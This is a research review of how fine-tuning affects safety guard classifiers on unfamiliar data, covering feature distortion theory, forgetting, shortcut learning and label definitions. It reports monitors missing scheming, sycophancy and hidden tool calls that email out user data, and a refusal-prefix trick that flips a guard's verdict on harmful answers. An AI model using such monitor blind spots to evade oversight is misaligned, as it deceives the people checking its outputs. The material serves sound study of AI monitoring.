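Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned guard, so its better score on OpenAI Moderation can't show whether tuning did harm. Elesedy and colleagues ran two tests that are more relevant to that question, but only on BeaverTails. In the first, they asked the untuned chat models whether each exchange was harmful, and the models wrongly flagged between 71% and 99% of the safe exchanges. In the second, they kept the chat model's weights fixed and trained only a new output head, which gave an AUPRC of 0.91 to 0.93. Adapting the weights inside the model therefore added 0.02 to 0.03 on familiar data. Running the same two tests on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat would have shown whether the adaptation also helped on unfamiliar data.

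### One experiment with both comparisons

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation*, compared tuned models with their own base models and with larger models. They used LoRA to tune two Chinese chat models from the Baichuan family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training set had 7,200 Chinese texts in six categories, including violence, gambling and harmless content. The unseen data were 3,000 posts from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, written in another language and labelled for hate speech.

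In the version shown here, the training data included explanations by GPT-4 as well as labels.

| F1 (%) | Chinese test set | Reddit | Twitter | 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model before tuning | 45.3 | 52.9 | 55.6 | 52.0 |
| 7B model after tuning | 76.8 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 72.3 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 93.0 |

Tuning improved the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 on the unseen posts by 27 to 34 points, as the first row shows. The tuned model beats GPT-4 on the Chinese test set but still trails it by 7 to 9 points on the unseen posts, because GPT-4 was much better at the task than the untuned model. Without the first row, a reader could wrongly conclude that tuning had taught the model Chinese moderation while making it worse at everything else.

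Ma and colleagues report that tuning on labels alone instead made performance on the unseen posts much worse, and that the tuned 13-billion-parameter model put every post in the same class. One of the label-only models also applied the label "discrimination or insult" to a friendly remark about how many languages Malaysian Indians speak. This is the clearest reported case of safety tuning that left a model worse on unseen data than its untuned version.

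This result still does not show a worse ranking, because Ma and colleagues recorded only the written verdicts, and a misplaced threshold could also have put every post in one class. They report the result in a chart without exact figures, and the caption and the text are inconsistent about whether it plots F1 or recall on harmless posts.

### Two models from the same pretrained weights

A before-and-after test needs data that the guard hasn't seen. Such data is hard to find for released guards because their developers trained them on very large safety datasets. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guards on a narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests guards on seven kinds of bad chatbot behaviour that the dataset leaves out.

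They built the training set from prompts in HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. They had one language model answer the prompts with varying levels of harmful intent and a second score the harm in each answer. This produced 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. They then added a classification head to a pretrained model and fine-tuned it on these conversations.

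Feng and colleagues set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. They then measured recall on each kind of unsafe conversation. A guard that assigned scores at random would have a recall of about 1%.

Feng and colleagues' prompted model started from the same pretrained weights, Google's Gemma 2 9B, but learned from more than 500,000 general instruction-following examples instead of safety labels. They gave it a written set of principles and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each conversation complied with them.

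| Recall (%) at 1% false positives | What the chatbot does | Tuned guard | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution unsafe | Gives harmful answers like those in training | 90.8 | 50.1 |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3 | 33.2 |
| Missing tools | Claims success after a tool fails, or invents a tool | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool secretly, for example to email out a user's data | 2.8 | 14.7 |
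| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning while trying to avoid detection | 37.1 | 10.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9 | 20.2 |
| Controlling | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions | 82.7 | 13.8 |
| Mean of the seven unseen kinds | | 31.3 | 13.6 |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard and 18.2% for the prompted model, but these include the in-distribution row. Without that row, the guard catches less than a third of unseen failures on average, compared with nine-tenths of familiar ones.

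The guard's recall depends heavily on the kind of failure. For scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, the test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and only the kind of answer is new. The guard does fairly well on these, and best on controlling behaviour. Overlap with the training data may partly explain that result, since an automated check found that 7.8% of the guard's training conversations matched the description of controlling behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the model that did the checking. Conversations with tool calls or code are quite unlike anything in the training set, and the guard misses almost all of the failures in them.

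The prompted model is better on exactly those three kinds of conversation, but two of the differences are tiny and leave both models close to chance. Only the result on hidden tool calls, 14.7% against 2.8%, suggests a real ability the guard lacks. In one of these conversations, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the chatbot emails the user's data to someone else before answering. A general model given the principles can apply them to such a case, whereas the guard learned what "unsafe" means only from harmful answers to ordinary questions.

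This is close to a before-and-after comparison, but the guard and the prompted model were trained separately from the same pretrained weights. Instruction training may have taught the prompted model something about tool calls that those weights didn't contain. The automated check matched 3.6% of the instruction data to the description of hidden tool calls, compared with 0.7% of the guard's data, though many of these matches may also be errors.

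The prompted model's low average is also a poor measure of how well it can distinguish safe from unsafe conversations. It sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, so the threshold had to be set too high to catch most unsafe ones. With the five other pretrained models that Feng and colleagues tried, the same method had a recall of zero on every test set, including the in-distribution one. This would happen if more than 1% of the safe conversations got the worst possible rating, because no threshold could then separate them from unsafe conversations with that rating. A score from the model's logits would have had fewer ties and might have done much better. The comparison therefore depends on one model and a crude score, and it probably underestimates the prompted model.

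The guard's recall figures also show only whether conversations with insecure code score higher than safe everyday chat. An operator of a coding assistant would want to know whether they score higher than conversations with secure code, but MOOD has none. Its only harmless out-of-distribution data are 500 safe conversations in Swahili. The guard flagged none of these, and the prompted model flagged 2.2%.

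MOOD's guards mostly fail by missing unfamiliar kinds of harm, while Alderete and colleagues' classifiers often flag harmless text. The test data probably explain much of the difference. OR-Bench's harmless prompts resemble the unsafe prompts in a typical safety dataset, and a chatbot's false report that it created a playlist, after the tool returned an error, resembles a safe answer.

### How much the base model could already do

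Pham and colleagues provide the fullest figures on tuning an existing guard model. They scored the smallest Qwen3Guard on 11 tests before and after tuning it on their 1,000 multi-format safety cases. The table lists the tests by the untuned model's F1 score, lowest first.

| Test | F1 before (%) | F1 after (%) | Source also used in tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 64.8 | No |
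| ATBench | 9.8 | 66.4 | No |
| DynaBench | 56.7 | 74.9 | No |
| SafeRLHF answers | 65.5 | 65.7 | No |
| ToxicChat prompts | 74.7 | 74.6 | Yes |
| WildGuard answers | 76.4 | 75.8 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 76.9 | 75.9 | Yes |
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 78.8 | 78.1 | No |
| Aegis 2.0 answers | 83.4 | 83.2 | Yes |
| WildGuard prompts | 85.2 | 85.6 | Yes |
| BeaverTails answers | 86.0 | 85.3 | Yes |

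The first three tests use logs of AI agents' actions or safety policies of a kind that the base model handled poorly. Tuning raised F1 on these tests by 45 points on average. On the eight tests of ordinary prompts and answers, which the base model already handled well, tuning lowered F1 by 0.35 points on average and by no more than about one point on any single test.

Most of the improvement came from tuning with the ordinary classification loss, which alone raised average F1 on the first three tests from 24% to 56%. The full method, which includes the special losses that Pham and colleagues designed, raised it to 69%. The wide range of formats in the training data probably helped. PolicyGuard-4B, a guard that other researchers trained to detect policy violations, has an F1 of 87.6% on PolicyGuardBench but only 7.1% on ATBench, where a prompted GPT-5.2 reaches 66.5%.

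The evidence that tuning caused almost no loss in performance is limited, because six of the eight ordinary tests come from the same sources as the tuning data and so test only familiar kinds of prompts. On the two tests from other sources, tuning lowered the score by 0.69 points on OpenAI Moderation and raised it by 0.14 on SafeRLHF. F1 also depends on the threshold, so some of the large gains may come from scores that moved across it rather than from better ranking.

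Even so, the contrast between the two groups of tests makes sense. The untrained Ettin models had hardly any ability to lose, which helps explain why they improved on unseen prompts after tuning. A capable model has less room to improve. The prompted 8-billion-parameter model in Alderete and colleagues' study, for example, has an AUROC of 0.994 on OR-Bench, so tuning it on Aegis could raise that score by at most 0.006 but could lower it by far more.

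Tuning a more capable pretrained model can still produce a better guard. Feng and colleagues trained guards from six pretrained models on the same data. In the Gemma 2 family, average recall on the seven unseen kinds of failure rose from 21% with 2 billion parameters to 33% with 27 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 21% with 1.5 billion to 28% with 32 billion. But size made almost no difference on the least familiar data. None of the six guards caught more than 3.1% of the conversations with hidden tool calls, and they caught almost none of those with insecure code.

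Tuning can also hurt a model that starts out weak. The Baichuan models had an F1 of 51% to 57% on the unseen posts before tuning. Tuning on labels alone made them worse, while tuning on labels with explanations made them much better. The form of the training data can therefore determine whether tuning helps or hurts the same base model.

The most direct way to measure the harm from tuning would be to score a capable prompted model before and after tuning. Ministral 3 8B Instruct is a natural candidate because its AUROC on all the unseen datasets is already known. Researchers could tune it on the 29,095 Aegis prompts used to train the small classifiers. If its AUROC on WildJailbreak stayed near 0.90, the small classifiers' low AUROC would most likely come from their size and pretraining. If it fell towards the small classifiers' range of 0.56 to 0.77, the tuning itself would be a large part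 of the cause.

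## How fine-tuning narrows the features a classifier relies on

Research on image classifiers offers one explanation for how fine-tuning could make a classifier rank unseen inputs less accurately. A model's features are the numbers in its hidden state, which the head combines into a score. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features, so it gives wrong scores to inputs whose features didn't change in the same way. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and they proved that it happens in a simple linear model and found signs of it in image classifiers. The evidence from guard models is much less direct.

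### Distortion in a tiny model

Take a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, and a single feature, b1x1 + b2x2. The head multiplies the feature by v:

score = v(b1x1 + b2x2)

Suppose x1 measures how much a prompt involves violence, x2 measures how much it involves fraud, and the true harm is x1 + x2. Pretraining has produced a good feature, with b1 = b2 = 1. The head starts at v = 0.2, so every score is a fifth of what it should be, but prompts are ranked correctly. The training set contains a single example, x = (1, 0) with a target of 1, so it has no examples of fraud.

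Training only the head (linear probing) raises v to 1, and the resulting frozen-feature probe is right everywhere.

In full fine-tuning, all three weights can change. Each moves against its gradient on the squared error (v·b1 − 1)². With very small steps (gradient flow), the rates of change are

v: 2(1 − v·b1) · b1

b1: 2(1 − v·b1) · v

b2: 0

The weight b2 doesn't change because x2 is zero in the only training example. The other two rates imply that v² and b1² grow equally fast, so v² − b1² stays at its starting value of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Training ends when v·b1 = 1, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b1 ≈ 1.26.

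| | v | b1 | b2 | Score of (1, 0), the training example | Score of (0, 1), true value 1.0 | Score of (0.9, 0), true value 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| After training the head alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| After training all weights | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Both methods fit the training example exactly. But full fine-tuning flips the order of two prompts, so the fraud prompt (0, 1) now scores below the slightly less harmful violent prompt (0.9, 0). Changing the threshold can't fix this order, even though every score in the last row is closer to its true value than before training.

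The ranking depends only on the ratio of b1 to b2, because v multiplies both. That ratio starts at the correct value of 1 and rises to 1.26. Stopping training early would reduce the ranking errors but not prevent them. The pair in the table switches order when the training example's score reaches about 0.58, and pairs with closer true values switch sooner.

The error comes from the head's poor starting value. If v started at 1, the training example would already have the right score and training would change nothing. If v started at 2, training would end with v ≈ 1.82 and b1 ≈ 0.55, and the model would score fraud too high instead of too low.

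### The general theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for models of the form f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns d inputs into k features and the vector v is the head. For one training example with target y, the gradient of the squared error on B is

2 · (vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ

Multiplying this by an input u at right angles to x gives zero, because xᵀu = 0. Training therefore leaves the features of u unchanged if u is at right angles to every training input, as fraud was in the example.

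The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The loss is squared error, and training takes vanishingly small steps.
- The pretrained features are within a distance ε of ideal features, which would work for both familiar and unfamiliar data.
- The training inputs span only m of the d possible directions, with m < d − k.
- The unfamiliar data vary in every direction, including those missing from the training data.
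- Every pretrained feature, and every mixture of them, depends at least partly on the missing directions.

The head can start at random values or at zero. At every moment of training, the mean squared error on unfamiliar data then satisfies

√error ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here w* is the true set of weights on the inputs, and σ is the smallest mean square of the unfamiliar data along any direction. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the pretrained features depend on the missing directions. The quantity φ² = |(v0ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²| measures how far the starting head v0 is from the ideal head v*.

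Suppose there is one feature, w* has length 1, σ is 1, the head starts at 0.2 instead of 1, and the feature is at 45 degrees to the missing directions. With a perfect feature (ε = 0), the root-mean-square error on unfamiliar data is at least about 0.17. This lower bound shrinks as the pretrained feature gets worse, and disappears when ε reaches 0.17, which corresponds to an angle of only about 10 degrees between the pretrained feature and the ideal one. The theorem is therefore informative only when the pretrained features are very good.

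In the small example, a link between the head and the features kept v² − b1² constant, and the proof uses the same link. For the model to score fraud correctly in that example, v would have to reach 1. But b1 would then be 1.4, and the training example would score 1.4 instead of 1. The model therefore can't be correct on both the direction in the training data and the one missing from it.

A frozen-feature probe avoids this problem. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the probe's error on unfamiliar data becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned model's as the pretrained features approach the ideal, under a few further conditions on the angles between features and data. In the same theory, though, full fine-tuning does better on familiar data when the features are imperfect, because it can correct the features there.

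The theorem concerns squared error, whereas AUROC measures ranking. If a model's scores on unseen prompts were all half their correct values, its squared error would be large but its AUROC would be perfect. Distortion harms the ranking only when it changes some directions relative to others, as it did in the small example.

### Tests on image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image datasets that differ from the training data. Some models, for example, learned from sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images, averaging 85.1% against 82.9% for linear probing, but less accurate on unfamiliar images, averaging 59.3% against 66.2%.

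The probes did better on eight of the ten unfamiliar datasets, but three datasets account for most of the average gap. The gap was 24 points for the sketch-trained models, but there the probe also did better on familiar images, so that result doesn't show a trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar data. Full fine-tuning did better on the other two datasets, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original data as closely as possible.

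Early stopping didn't close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probes. The quality of the pretrained features also mattered. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning beat the probe on unfamiliar animal photographs, 71% to 66%.

They also found that, in one of the animal datasets, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as the theory requires, but the difference is small. In the linear model, features in the missing directions don't move at all, whereas here the features of unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Distortion may still explain the lower accuracy, since the direction of movement also matters, but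 these distances are weak evidence for it.

All these experiments compare two ways of training on the same labels. None compares a tuned classifier with a model that could already do the task, such as a prompted chat model. Applying the results to guards means extrapolating twice, from images to text and from a frozen-feature probe to an untuned base model.

### Tests on language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the theory to transformers, the type of network used in current language models. They approximate a short period of fine-tuning by treating the model as linear in its weights near the starting point. In this approximation, training on one example changes another input's logits in two ways. Updating the head causes a change that depends on how similar the two inputs' pretrained features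 are. Updating the features causes a change that grows with the square of the head's weights. Linear probing produces only the first change, while full fine-tuning produces both.

In the small example, fine-tuning raises the fraud prompt's score only by changing the head, but it raises the violent prompt's score by changing the feature as well. Tomihari and Sato also derive Kumar and colleagues' result that features at right angles to the training data stay fixed, but only for a linear feature extractor. In a transformer, very different prompts pass through many of the same weights, so training on one will usually change the features of the other. The theory doesn't predict whether that change will help or hurt.

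Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested whether RoBERTa, an encoder with 110 million parameters, loses features during fine-tuning. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured how far each text's features lay from those of the training texts, and used that distance to detect texts from outside the training data. They set the cut-off so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar texts, then counted how many unfamiliar texts it also accepted.

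The clearest example involves two sets of film reviews, one averaging 19 tokens and the other 230. Before fine-tuning, a detector fitted to RoBERTa's features for the short reviews mistook 0.01% of the long ones for familiar text. After RoBERTa had learned to classify the short reviews as positive or negative, the detector mistook 91% of the long ones for familiar text. Length has little to do with whether a review is positive, and fine-tuning made it harder to predict a sentence's length from the features. It also made it harder to tell whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, while accuracy on the short reviews rose.

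Chen and colleagues found the same effect in toxicity classifiers. When they trained a classifier on tweets, the share of Wikipedia comments that the detector accepted as familiar rose from 44% to 88%. When they trained on Wikipedia comments instead, the share of tweets it accepted rose from 74% to 96%.

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the unfamiliar texts belonged to new classes, such as a type of customer request that was absent from training. The detector accepted 34% of these texts on average, down from 71% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore made differences related to the task easier to detect, while making other differences harder to detect.

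These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning a text classifier can hide general properties of a text, but they don't show that it makes the classifier worse at ranking harmful texts. A toxicity classifier may even benefit from ignoring the length of a comment. The loss would matter if detecting a new type of harm depended on the features that became harder to read, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

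### Activations inside a guard

Feng and colleagues, who built the MOOD benchmark of unfamiliar chatbot failures, examined a guard's features directly. They took the final-layer activations of their fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter guard on 200 conversations from each test set, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

Conversations like the training data lay mainly along a single line, with safe conversations towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Feng and colleagues call this line the in-distribution safe–unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling answers also fell along it, although the guard had never trained on either. Conversations with insecure code or deceptive tool calls lay far from the line, and the guard almost always missed them.

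Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that don't matter within its training set. This would explain why the guard represents several unfamiliar kinds of conversation so similarly to familiar ones. But they show the activations only after fine-tuning, and the pretrained model might have represented these conversations similarly too.

Another of their experiments is evidence against a general collapse. They combined a smaller guard's score with each conversation's distance from the safe training conversations, measured using the activations of either the guard or its pretrained base model. If fine-tuning had erased the differences between familiar and unfamiliar conversations, the base model's activations should have worked better. With activations taken at the last token, average recall on the seven unseen kinds of failure was 38% using the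 guard's activations and 32% using the base model's. When they averaged the activations over all tokens, both gave 32%. The guard's activations probably did better at the last token because its head computes the verdict from that token, so fine-tuning gathers information about the whole conversation there.

The harmless Swahili conversations show even more clearly that information can survive without affecting the verdict. The guard alone flagged none of them, but when Feng and colleagues added the distance measure, the combined system flagged 98%. The guard's activations still distinguished Swahili from the English training data, although its safety score didn't reflect the difference.

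The features a classifier relies on can narrow in two ways. Fine-tuning can make a distinction unreadable from the features, as happened with review length in RoBERTa. It can also leave the distinction in the features while the score doesn't reflect it or reflects it wrongly. A researcher could tell these apart by training new frozen-feature probes on the base model and the tuned guard, using labelled examples of the unfamiliar harm. If the guard's probe ranked new examples of that harm at least as accurately as the base model's probe, the information would still be in the guard's features, and the problem would be in the guard's own head.

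*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) reports something closer to the second kind of narrowing in a related classifier. The study compared how a Llama chat model and a relative trained further on cybersecurity text recognised malicious scripts. Fetterman switched off parts of each network, or copied activations from one script to another, to find the parts that determined the verdict. The security model used a route already present in Llama but depended more on particular command words. It did better on ordinary scripts but missed some rewritten malicious ones that Llama caught. In the best-understood of these misses, the network still carried a signal that the script was malicious, but later processing reversed the signal's effect.

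This comparison between related models shows that specialised training can make a classifier more brittle while improving its results on the usual tests. But the security model's training included a large body of technical text and general instructions. It was not fine-tuned on a set of safety labels, so a guard model may not change in the same way.

### Worse rankings with the features frozen

Feature distortion can't be the only reason that classifiers rank unseen prompts badly, because probes trained on frozen features also rank them badly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained on XSTest, a small dataset in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. On held-out XSTest prompts, probes on four language models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, whose prompts come from other authors, the AUROCs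 fell to 0.67 to 0.84. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

The models' features had not changed, so the loss must have come from how the probes used them or from the new prompts being harder. A classifier that used the prompt's text instead of a language model's features also did worse on OR-Bench, but its AUROC fell less, from 0.73 to 0.64. The probes had apparently learned a distinction that worked well for XSTest but only partly applied to prompts written differently.

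This result also helps interpret the over-flagging by Alderete and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers. The probes show that a classifier can over-flag heavily even when training leaves every feature intact, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the models and training data differ.

Alderete and colleagues' decoder scored about the same on WildJailbreak whether it used a new head or answered with a verdict word. Its balanced accuracy was 56.5% with a new head and 57.7% with a verdict word after full fine-tuning, and 54.5% and 55.7% with LoRA. Kumar and colleagues' theorem might lead one to expect less distortion with a verdict word, because the damage in the theorem depends on how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and a guard that answers with a verdict word has no random head.

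This is only a weak test of the theory. Before fine-tuning, the decoder's output layer chose between "safe" and "unsafe" no better than chance, so it may have been almost as poor a starting point as a random head. The versions that generated a verdict also read only half as much of each prompt. And the theorem requires good pretrained features, but we can't tell from chance-level verdicts whether the decoder had them. If a prompted chat model already classifies well, its output layer starts closer to the ideal, so by the theorem's logic fine-tuning should distort its features less, though no one has proved this for a real language model.

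Freezing the features isn't reliably better, either. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares probes, which leave the model's features frozen, with prompted and fine-tuned models at recognising high-stakes conversations. The probes had a higher AUROC than a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model was among the best classifiers overall. The Llama result suggests that distortion doesn't always outweigh the benefits of adapting the features.

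### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also harm a classifier through forgetting, in which training changes the weights behind an ability the base model had and the ability is lost. Forgetting makes the features of unfamiliar inputs, or the processing that produces them, worse. In pure feature distortion, those features stay the same and cause errors because the head has changed. In the small example, forgetting would be a change in b2, the weight that measures fraud. Both can happen in the same model. Kumar and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar images moved almost as far as those of familiar ones, which is compatible with either.

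Training a model on a narrow classification task can severely damage its other abilities. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) reports results from fully fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on RTE rose from 82% to 89%, but the average score on four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming fell from 0.62 to 0.14, and the programming score fell to zero. With LoRA, the average stayed at 0.62 and accuracy on RTE reached 87%.

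Such figures don't show how much knowledge the model lost. A model that has learned to answer everything with a short label will fail a programming test even if it still has the knowledge to write the program. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. One of them then gave a carbohydrate value even for the input "Hello, world!". Before tuning, the three models recognised 99% of inputs that were unrelated to food, but afterwards only 23%. Across 19 comparisons of a model before and after tuning for mathematics, programming or nutrition, scores on general abilities fell by 33 points on average.

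A guard's only job is to give a verdict, so always answering with a label is not a problem. But it must still understand the text well enough to recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm. Tests that require a written answer probably overstate the loss of that understanding.

A closer example comes from a family of small encoders for safety and privacy. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tests them on tasks outside safety, including Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Omni, a more general guard in the family, builds on the pretraining of GLiNER2, a general-purpose text classifier. Omni scored 59% on Banking77, compared with 70% for GLiNER2, and 74% on classifying film reviews, 12 points below GLiNER2. The two most specialised guards had accuracies of 8% and 1% on Banking77, but comparing them with GLiNER2 is less fair. They have about 60 million fewer parameters, so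 they can't be the same model after further training, and the gap doesn't measure forgetting.

A guard that gets worse at sorting banking questions hasn't necessarily become worse at recognising harm. The most relevant measurements come from Pham and colleagues, whose guard did almost as well as before on ordinary safety tests, most of them drawn from the same sources as its tuning data. A guard can therefore learn new formats without forgetting a task that its tuning data still covers. These results are much weaker evidence about abilities that the tuning data never exercises.

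## What labels and benchmarks teach besides harmfulness

A guard can also do worse on unseen prompts because of its training examples. In a safety dataset, the unsafe texts often share properties unrelated to harm, such as their source, their length or a stock phrase. A guard that relies on these properties will score well on held-out data from the same source, where they still predict the label, and worse on data where they don't. The labels can also lower its score on another dataset, which may set a different boundary between safe and unsafe.

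### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. A refusal is one such feature for guards that check a chatbot's answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced this shortcut to how developers collect answers to harmful prompts. Developers tend to get the safe answers from chat models that refuse, and the harmful ones from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, the training set for the guard WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". A chatbot could apologise, decline and then give the dangerous instructions anyway, but the dataset has no example of this.

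To test for the shortcut, the team put a refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request" in front of 282 otherwise unchanged harmful answers. At least one of the three refusals they tried flipped WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the answers. Three control sentences, one of them about the capital of France, did this on only 0.7%. WildGuard had caught 67.4% of the answers without the added text, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.4% of the verdicts, while "I cannot" alone flipped 4.6% and "fulfill your request" alone flipped none.

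Two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or on data derived from it were much less sensitive. Refusals flipped about 5% of their verdicts, hardly more than the control sentences did. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explain the danger or offer other help, so a stock refusal is a less reliable sign of a safe answer in that dataset. The guards also differ in their base models, so this comparison can't prove that the data caused the difference. But the data is the most likely cause, because the effect in WildGuard is so large and its training set contains no counterexamples.

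In a second case, a classifier came to depend on one kind of text during fine-tuning. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tuned Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small encoder for detecting malicious instructions hidden in documents. In their first version of the training data, the malicious examples were about 20 words long and the harmless ones about 120, so a classifier could have reached near-perfect accuracy from length alone. They fixed this by placing each malicious instruction in the middle of an ordinary document, drawn from eight collections that included emails, chat data and Wikipedia.

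They then made three passes (epochs) through about 32,000 training documents and tested the classifier on 8,002 others from the same collections.

| | Before tuning | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all test documents | 0.931 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| F1, all test documents | 0.240 | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Harmless Wikipedia texts flagged | 0% | 0% | 31% | 47% |

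By the third epoch, the classifier flagged almost half of the harmless Wikipedia texts but 3% or less of every other collection. This difference doesn't show in the overall scores, and a developer who chose the checkpoint with the best F1 would get the one with the most false alarms on Wikipedia.

A second encoder, PIGuard, developed the same fault and flagged 39% of the harmless Wikipedia texts. But a probe with only 4,097 parameters, trained on the frozen features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flagged 0.3% of the harmless Wikipedia texts and caught every malicious one. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the shortcut comes from fine-tuning a whole encoder, not from the data.

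That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The probe used a much larger model, so its success could be due to that model's better features rather than to freezing them. Training only a new head on a frozen Prompt Guard 2 would separate the two explanations.

It's also unclear why the encoders would learn this shortcut, since the harmless and malicious documents came from the same eight collections. Some of the malicious instructions may have been missing from the encoders' input. That input was limited to the first 256 tokens of each document, and an instruction in the middle of a long Wikipedia article may fall beyond that. The label would then be unpredictable from the truncated text. But the probe had the same limit and missed no malicious documents, which counts against this explanation unless it truncated the documents differently.

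The false alarms don't necessarily mean that the classifier got worse at ranking texts, either. Between the first and third epochs, the share of malicious Wikipedia texts it caught rose from about 29% to 78%. Both results could lie on the same ROC curve, since training may simply have raised the scores of all Wikipedia texts. If so, a separate threshold for Wikipedia would remove the false alarms.

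Probes can learn shortcuts too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Many of these datasets contain only one class, so a probe that recognises the formatting of a collection of office emails, for example, can label all of them correctly without detecting any attack. With ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points.

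Fomin also looked for the features responsible, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each feature j, the method compares the classifier's weight w_j with the weight it gets when dataset i is missing from training, written w_j^(−i):

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature is useful whichever datasets are present if r_j is close to 1, but its usefulness depends on one particular dataset if r_j is near zero or negative. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts. A classifier trained on the same kind of features also identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

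Part of the drop in AUROC may come from the way Fomin pooled the results. A different probe scored each held-out dataset, and even if two probes rank prompts equally well, one can give higher scores overall than the other. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on a group of five datasets that contain both classes, so pooling and single-class datasets can't explain the whole decline.

### Different definitions of "unsafe"

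A guard can score worse on a new dataset even when it applies its own rules correctly. The datasets that Alderete and colleagues used were labelled in very different ways. People labelled every prompt in Aegis 2.0, but only 56% of those in ToxicChat. Language models wrote the prompts in WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, and the labels record what kind of prompt each was meant to be. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that checked samples from several benchmarks against one common policy and changed the labels that contradicted it. According to the paper, these changes often reflect different assumptions or borderline cases and don't mean the original labels were wrong.

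Qwen3Guard's three severity levels make it possible to see how much the definition matters. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it can label a text "controversial", meaning that its harmfulness depends on context or that different applications would treat it differently. An operator decides whether to count controversial texts as unsafe or safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for both settings, shown here for the 8-billion-parameter model.

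| F1 (%) | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis (the first version) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
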